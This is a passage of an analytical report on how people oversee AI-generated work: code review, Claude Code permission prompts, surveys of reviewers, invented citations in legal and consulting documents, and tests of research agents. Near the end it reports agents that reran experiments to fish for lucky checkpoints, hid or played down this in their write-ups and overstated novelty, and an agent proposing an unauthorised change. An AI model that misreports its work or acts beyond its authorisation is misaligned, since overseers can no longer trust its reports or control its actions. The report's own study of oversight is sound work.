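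Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar finding from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

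The delays followed the pattern that queueing theory predicts when reviewers are close to capacity. Before the surge, one in ten of the pull requests with a written human comment took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across the company fell, but mainly because fewer pull requests joined this queue.

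### Why few reversals do not prove that quality held

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. One might expect more reverts if less human review had let many more faults through.

The researchers also looked at what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. After an AI-written one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

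This is decent evidence that quality did not collapse, which is also how He and colleagues interpret it. It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change:

revert rate = fault rate × share of faults that lead to a revert

If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, the revert rate is 2 per cent. It is still 2 per cent if 8 per cent of changes are faulty and developers revert only a quarter of them. This is quite possible when fewer people read the code, because fewer people can notice its faults. Silent defects may also take longer to surface than the study lasted.

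Developers also repair most faults with a new change instead of a revert. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimates imply 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Those fixes could be clearing a backlog of old faults that AI made easier to repair, or they could be correcting new AI-written code. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but the researchers did not have access to it. They inferred the type of each change from its title and branch name, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so the figure for bug fixes is uncertain.

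The follow-up test is also incomplete because it counts only fixes by the original author. It misses faults that a colleague repaired or that a customer found in month three.

### How much AI-written code on GitHub gets a human review

Estimates of the share of AI-written pull requests that no person reviews range from about 12 to 84 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things at different times.

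The highest figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories on GitHub, the main public site for software projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and another 23 per cent had comments only from AI systems. But the study counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if somebody had read and silently approved it. By that rule, the company's human review rate at the end would have been 21 per cent instead of 68.

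Much of the gap between agents' and people's pull requests also disappears when the comparison is limited to projects where both had submitted work. In those projects, a person visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the human ones. But 26 per cent of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2 per cent on the human ones.

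Code that no person reviewed does not always enter a product. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45 per cent of the agent pull requests that only AI systems had reviewed, compared with 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. Many of the rest were abandoned.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked only at merged work. Of 364 agent pull requests the researchers inspected by hand, 79 per cent were merged without any visible exchange of feedback or changes by a reviewer. People had visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but on only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may do their checking inside the tool before they open a pull request, and GitHub would have no record of that. They seem unlikely to be that much more careless than Copilot users.

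The most encouraging figures come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 per cent, close to the figure for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14 per cent. The median time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

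Developers seem to choose which kinds of agent work to merge without review. In projects that merged some work without review, 69 per cent of agents' pull requests for tests had no human review, compared with 41 per cent for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 per cent for bug fixes. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security changes drew more interaction from reviewers than agents' other work, and developers merged 61.5 per cent of them, 17.7 percentage points less than for human security changes.

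Checking risky changes first is sensible, but skipping review of the tests may create more work than it saves. Later reviewers rely on those tests, and a test that checks the wrong thing will help faulty code pass for as long as the test stays in the project.

It also matters who did the reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the discussion, then averaged across projects. (These figures cover the whole period and give small projects the same weight as large ones, so the share with no review is higher than the latest monthly figure.)

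| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or whoever ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent work that was independently reviewed depends on who counts as the author. It is about 65 per cent if the agent is the author, since the developer who ran it is then an independent reviewer, and 25 per cent if the developer is. The figure for human work is 48 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. The second seems closer to what people usually want from review, because whoever asked for the change wants it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. In the 40 per cent of agent work that only the developer reviewed, some of the comments are probably instructions to the agent. But a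 developer who reads an agent's code is checking something they did not write, so counting this as no review at all would be too harsh.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Permission prompts leave a simpler record because the user either approves or refuses. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. In an article in March, Anthropic had put prompt approvals at 93 per cent.

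Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex and look harder at plans. The experiment in which 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command makes the first claim believable. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent is poor evidence for the second, because a plan contains many steps. If users had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each step, independent of the others, they would object to at least one step in 39 per cent of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, because it often means "do it another way" at a stage when changes take almost no effort.

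The 97 per cent figure covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If those commands are included, the share of the agent's actions that users let through must be higher than 97 per cent.

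Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred with manual approval and in auto mode, where a classifier checks the riskier actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that an automatic safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm rated 7 or above includes deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

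These are shares of flagged sessions, and the article does not report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. The shares could therefore differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm, and the system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Auto mode sessions might trigger more harmless flags because, for instance, the agent does more in them.

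Users also chose their mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm because the work is riskier, not because of the approval prompts. But an agent in auto mode tends to run longer and so has more chances to cause harm in a session, which would make its lower figure more impressive. To separate these effects, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to a mode and report serious harm per thousand sessions, flagged or not.

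### What experienced users do instead

Users may still supervise an AI agent after they stop approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

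Anthropic interprets the figures as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but part of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who turn on automatic approval can no longer object by refusing a prompt and have to interrupt instead.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of them. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had all the help they needed.

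Selection may explain part of this rise too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people are unlikely to resemble typical beginners, and those who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it was the default.

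Watching also works better for some tasks than others. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a user can easily follow, but in January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Interrupting comes too late to stop a single destructive command. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

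### Submissions to a theory conference

The same pressure affects people who review research. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665, at least twice as many as for either of those.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, authors may submit no more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. For the 2026 edition, STOC offered authors an optional automated review of their papers.

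The new rules put some of the checking back on the author, a step that Gusev and Bernal Neira expect to disappear. Someone who has generated five papers must now learn to explain all five in public. A video cannot show that a proof is correct, and an author could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Like an agent's restatement of its task, a video is better at exposing a lack of understanding than at proving understanding.

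Extra submissions are a bigger problem when they don't bring extra reviewers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reports that much of the recent growth in submissions across such conferences comes from papers with no author qualified to review. About 20 per cent of the papers submitted to ICLR for 2026 had no author among its reviewers. The conference rejected a quarter of these before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

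That lower rate suggests reviewers could still tell weaker papers from stronger ones, though each weak paper took time that another paper needed. The STOC figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused, or whether reviewers missed more errors as a result.

### Carelessness or sound work

A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the work is sound, as with the plans that Atlassian's engineers approved. When faults are rare, the rate hardly depends on how many of them the reviewer catches. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and users never refuse a safe one. A user who catches every dangerous command will approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and one who catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones will approve 99.99 per cent. On these assumptions, even a 97 per cent approval rate would be lower than a perfect reviewer's, so most of the refusals in Claude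 Code may well have nothing to do with danger.

A change in the approval rate over time is a little more informative. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent of the second half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human work in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

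The researchers lean towards habituation, meaning that people look less closely after a run of good experiences. Their main reason is that reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that someone whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

This argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of inspection. Most comments on code point out something to change. If the agents improved, reviewers would find fewer problems, so they would approve more and comment less even if they were just as attentive. The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals, but it uses the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

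Agarwal and colleagues present their finding of wider review as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' finding, but both can be true. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when the share of unreviewed agent work began to fall. More people could also be reviewing agents' code while each looks at it less closely.

Records of how the approved work turned out would be much better evidence. If reviewers approve more because the agents' work merits it, the number of faults per hundred approved changes should stay level or fall as approvals rise, but if reviewers have become careless, it should increase. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind by tracking how often developers have to fix agents' pull requests after merging them, compared with human ones under the same conditions. It also cites an analysis which found that developers later changed agents' code less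 often than human code, but that their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Less frequent change might mean that the code was better, or that developers avoided changing code they did not understand.

Later fixes reveal only the faults that somebody found. Planting errors or carefully checking a random sample would help to estimate how many were missed. The sample should include some refused items, because if they are no worse than the approved ones, the refusals were not protecting anybody. The time a user takes to respond to a prompt is easier to measure. Nobody can read a long command in half a second, but a slower response doesn't prove that the user read it, since they may have been doing something else.

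None of this would show what human approval adds to an automated check. The company that doubled its output was well placed to test this, because it had already decided that some changes could go in on automatic approval alone. It could have randomly chosen which low-risk changes also needed a person's approval, then counted the faults in both groups a few months later.

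## What reviewers say they do

GitHub's records cannot show whether someone who approved a change without comment read it carefully or, if they did not, why. Surveys and interviews can provide some of this information, because reviewers know which checks they make and what stops them from making more. But these methods cannot measure the share of faults reviewers catch, because reviewers cannot report faults they did not notice. The programmers who missed silent defects were nearly as confident as those who found them.

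### Members of the public

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a US public-service advertising organisation, surveyed 1,503 people chosen to match the US population. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of them thought generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2 per cent thought it never does.

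Respondents then answered an open question about whether they check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent said they check at least some of the time and 24 per cent said rarely or never. Only 13 per cent said they always check. The order of the questions may have raised the 75 per cent figure. Respondents had just said how often AI makes various kinds of mistake, and someone who has just agreed that it gets facts wrong may be reluctant to admit to not checking.

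Many people who check AI answers said they had seen AI make mistakes, or that the work was important and they were responsible for it. A quarter of respondents mentioned comparing the answer with another source, usually through a search engine. Some follow the links the AI provides, and a few ask another AI tool or a person who knows the subject. Others check whether the answer is relevant, because AI has misread their requests before. Kelley and colleagues describe no checks on other consequences of using an answer, but their question did not ask about them.

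About 11 per cent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when errors are hard to spot. For example, a manager who reads "removed 4,000 inactive accounts" sees nothing suspicious.

People who don't check often said the task was unimportant, which is a good reason if a mistake would matter less than the time spent checking. Others said checking defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI. This is a weaker reason, because someone who missed the AI's mistakes would also come to trust it.

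Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got about four helpful marks for each unhelpful one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to verify results quickly, which neither phrase explains.

Kelley and colleagues found little earlier research on how people check AI output in everyday use. One exception is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues. Participants described checking output against the sources it cited or independent ones, and said lack of time limited their critical thinking. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

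These are correlations between people's own ratings. Someone may trust the AI most on tasks it does well, where less checking is reasonable. But if self-confidence does lead people to check, the heart-sound experiment is worrying, because participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the failing AI.

### Organisations

The share of organisations that say they check AI output depends heavily on what they are asked. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The state of AI*. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27 per cent said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. A similar share said employees checked 20 per cent or less.

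*AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, of which 700 used AI. When asked how much human oversight they apply to AI outputs or decisions, 84 per cent of those 700 reported at least some human input or checking, 67 per cent reported significant input or checking, and 2 per cent reported none.

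The two results are compatible. A business that checks one output in ten belongs in McKinsey's lowest group but could truthfully tell DSIT that it does some checking. Also, DSIT interviewed whoever was responsible for technology, and that person may not know how closely a colleague in marketing reads a draft. DSIT acknowledges that its survey misses AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge.

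Senior staff may also see less of the strain. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 47 per cent of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one negative effect of using AI at work, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. The effects included mental fatigue and feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also lists deciding when outputs need human validation among the practices it associates with companies that profit most from AI, though this does not show that the practice caused the profits.

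Even an exact figure for the share of output checked would say little about protection:

share of faulty outputs stopped = share of outputs checked × catch rate

A company that checks all its output and catches 20 per cent of the faults would look much better in McKinsey's survey than one that checks 40 per cent at random and catches 60 per cent of the faults there. The second company stops more faults, 24 per cent of the total.

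### What software reviewers want from AI-written code

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) both report on 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. The papers have the same four authors and almost certainly use the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

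Respondents answered matched questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Reviewers who said they would | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
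| Pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reasoning through critical cases is a good way to look for silent defects, but it is hard to do well, as the programmers in the experiment with such defects found.

Few respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* rejected AI-written code on principle. They were willing to spend time on a pull request if it was limited in scope, justified in terms of the project, and supported by more evidence than passing automatic checks. They also wanted a person to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose and do the testing that the author skipped.

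Some projects have turned similar expectations into rules. The same paper cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required disclosure.

In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues ran a larger study inside one multinational software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 usable survey responses, many of them partial. Different people answered different questions, and the overall response rate was 9 per cent.

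Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71 per cent said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent. Fifty-six per cent spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and so whether the system did what the person meant. Some developers made this shift because AI had already fixed small faults, but others made it because they no longer had time to read every line. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47 per cent said more often than before and 19 per cent said less often. Forty-nine per cent of respondents also said they more often met code authors who could not explain or justify a change.

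The interviews and the survey sometimes gave different results. Interviewees complained about authors who passed review comments to an AI agent and came back with the problem unsolved. When asked how often changes failed to address their comments, 31 per cent of survey respondents said less often than before and 24 per cent said more often. The difference may arise because Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees for having the heaviest review loads. Interviews can show how a problem arises, but they can also make it seem more common than it is.

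### Supervising agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning during the task, and those who looked at its logs usually skimmed them.

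The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. Developers often first noticed a problem when the agent was taking unusually long. Correcting the agent partway through was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, but this is weak evidence that they watch it more closely. Some may look up only because the agent has been running for twenty minutes, and the records count those interruptions too.

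Besides relying on the plan, the developers used three shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed it for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the code "looked legit".

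Each shortcut saves time, but the last one skips review where the reviewer is least able to notice a fault. Some developers became more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, though both agents may miss the same problem.

These reviewers did not check everything equally closely. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Lighter review is reasonable for a prototype because its errors can do less harm, unless someone later turns it into a product.

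Beyond these 17 people, 40.2 per cent of the practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Their oversight varied with the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and time pressure. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely would turn "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Others set limits in advance, such as folders the agent may not touch. These limits work when nobody is watching, but someone has to foresee what needs protecting.

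### Strategies that reviewers find useful

Newman and colleagues asked developers which of 14 changes to how their teams work were most helpful. The table lists eight of these changes.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and the decisions behind the change | 36% | 26% |
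| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only once the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The company provides training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| The team holds meetings or sends messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

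The two most popular strategies return work to the author. The first restores the author's own check, which Gusev and Bernal Neira expect to disappear, but this check may need enforcing. One engineering manager asks authors to run a review agent before they submit a change, then runs it again to see whether they did.

An explanation of intent gives the reviewer the code's purpose, which the code itself does not contain. If the account clean-up comes with the explanation "remove customers who have stopped buying", a reviewer can see that a rule based on logins does something else. Business documentation could supply the missing fact that some customers order by telephone, even without logging in.

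The ranking is based on respondents' opinions, and Newman and colleagues warn that rating a strategy as helpful doesn't show that it works. Reviewers may favor a strategy because it makes reviewing less tiring, whether or not it helps them catch more faults. Training may have ranked low partly because few respondents had seen it used.

In answer to a separate question, 57 per cent of developers said they were selective about what they examined within a pull request. This could be efficient or could lead them to miss faults, depending on what they leave out, and a survey cannot show which.

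Most of the survey's respondents (82 per cent) had also used AI to help with reviews. They did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of work than those who had not. If anything, they found it slightly harder, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try AI.

### Where answers and behaviour differ

Reviewers say they demand more of AI-written code, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a person or of an AI. The label had no statistically clear effect, but greater complexity made developers accept more of the incorrect revisions. In an experiment with 28 students, those who knew an AI had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking.

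The survey respondents may still be right about how they review, because the experiment with 385 developers changed only a label on one revision. At work, reviewers may also face a large change from an author who cannot explain it. At the company that doubled its output, AI-labelled pull requests received 9 per cent more human comments than others. This fits the survey, but the difference is small given that 61 per cent of respondents say they require more evidence.

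The gap between what reviewers say and what they do is wider for permission prompts. People say they adjust their oversight to the risk, yet Claude Code users approve more than 90 per cent of prompts, and most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. A person can sincerely intend to look harder at risky actions and still not recognise one among dozens of harmless requests.

Self-reports can also conflict with each other. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78 per cent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews. But 54 per cent said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. All three could be true if AI finds some faults that people would have missed but makes them less careful about the rest. To find out whether the reviews had improved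 overall, the company would have to plant errors and compare how many its developers catch with and without AI.

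## Incidents, and who answers for a failed review

Surveys depend on what reviewers remember and are willing to admit. When a fault gets past reviewers and causes trouble, a judge or a client can demand a fuller account, which sometimes shows what each reviewer could see and why nobody stopped the fault.

### Invented cases in court filings

AI systems sometimes invent the court decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving invented material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most of these decisions involve people who were representing themselves.

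The figure comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer. The yearly count rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

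*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives one of the fullest accounts of such a failure. A small immigration firm had law graduates who were not yet licensed to practise write the legal arguments in its briefs. The firm said it banned generative AI and required the graduates to check their own citations. A licensed lawyer reviewed and signed each brief, but the firm's lawyers did not normally check the citations.

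The opening brief in this case cited two decisions that do not exist and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. A search for either invented case would have found nothing, but nobody searched. The lawyer who signed the brief relied on the graduate, and the ban on AI gave him a reason not to suspect its use. The government's lawyers had an incentive to find weaknesses in the brief, but they did not point out the false citations.

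A colleague of the signer noticed the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. The firm told the court that the citations were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the argument. At the hearing, the colleague denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible.

The judges held that using AI broke no rule. The violation came when a lawyer signed and filed the brief, because whoever signs must read every cited authority and make sure that it is real and that the brief describes it accurately. They fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. The punishment says little about how seriously the court takes a failed check alone, since the judges attributed its severity to the repeated lack of candour. (The clients won their appeal anyway.)

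The firm's reply brief cited a real decision for a point about translation errors, but the decision concerned a late request to reopen a case. Searching for the case would not have revealed the mistake; someone had to read the decision. The judges thought such inaccuracies might prove more dangerous than invented cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. They cited research in which one AI tool sold to lawyers gave invented or inaccurate answers to 17 per cent of a set of queries in 2024, and another did so for 33 per cent. They accepted that newer tools may do better.

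More elaborate safeguards can fail too. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, requires its lawyers to complete training before they use generative AI, and reviews citations separately. In April 2026 it apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion containing invented material. In a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said that staff had not followed its AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors, which opposing lawyers later found.

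The review also missed errors that people appear to have made by hand, so the citation checking was probably weak in general. Haste may have contributed, since Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the filing as an emergency motion.

### Reports with sources that do not exist

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine a system that enforces the conditions on welfare payments. The final report credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had not written and cited them on six pages.

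DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of letters about the affair, helps explain how this happened. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, jobs that must have seemed clerical, and later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. It acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use. The department's staff therefore had no particular reason to suspect the footnotes.

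Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Crawford's university, was suspicious at once. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Rudge had never heard of the book and that its title lay outside Crawford's field. A civil servant could have read the same footnote repeatedly without noticing anything odd, but a library catalogue would have shown whether the book existed.

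The complaint also covered a real article by another academic, Terry Carney. The report gave the article the wrong title and, according to the complaint, used it to support a recommendation about system design when it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings had not changed. The department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587 back, and Deloitte agreed. The findings may well be sound, but if removing a source makes no difference to a finding, the source was not supporting it. Readers of the original report could not tell which footnotes supported the findings.

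In 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, exposed several similar cases. It reported that 16 of the 27 sources in a report by EY Canada were invented, misattributed or linked to broken pages. EY withdrew the report, which named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, the report valued both the whole market for loyalty programmes and unclaimed loyalty points at $200 billion. A careful reader could have questioned the identical figures without looking anything up.

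KPMG withdrew a report after GPTZero found that only five of 45 citations in it led accurately to real sources. Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* also reports that the Financial Times confirmed several of the problems. The OECD's incident monitor entry *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) lists four more reports with invented citations. GPTZero gains publicity from such findings, but anyone can check whether a link works.

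At two minutes each, a reviewer could have looked up all 45 of KPMG's citations in an hour and a half. One likely reason nobody did is that a complete, properly formatted reference used to be fair evidence that someone had consulted the source. An AI system can produce the reference without the source, so a reviewer who trusts it is relying on a check that the author may never have made.

### Faults that reviewers caught

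Reviewers do catch serious faults. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the maintainer of a software project refused a change that an agent had proposed without authorisation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

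The agents competently ran hundreds of experiments without technical help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them within hours and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the other, complained that dense and heavily hedged writing obscured what the agent had done.

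Nguyen and Africa had spent months on the same questions, so they knew what adequate data would look like. An ordinary conference reviewer might have been less sure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The authors' involvement also makes the test less fair. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. With only two papers, both poor, the test cannot show whether they would have accepted a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Still, the criticisms are specific enough to check, and an agent using a different model and different software made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

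In the other research case, the agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human method it had not seen, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

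Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary at random along a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were.

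Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reviewer could have confirmed every sentence and still believed that the methods worked. The researchers discovered otherwise because they could read the agents' reasoning and examine the runs. They point out that having to check each result undercuts the value of giving the research to an agent.

### Why published cases give no rates

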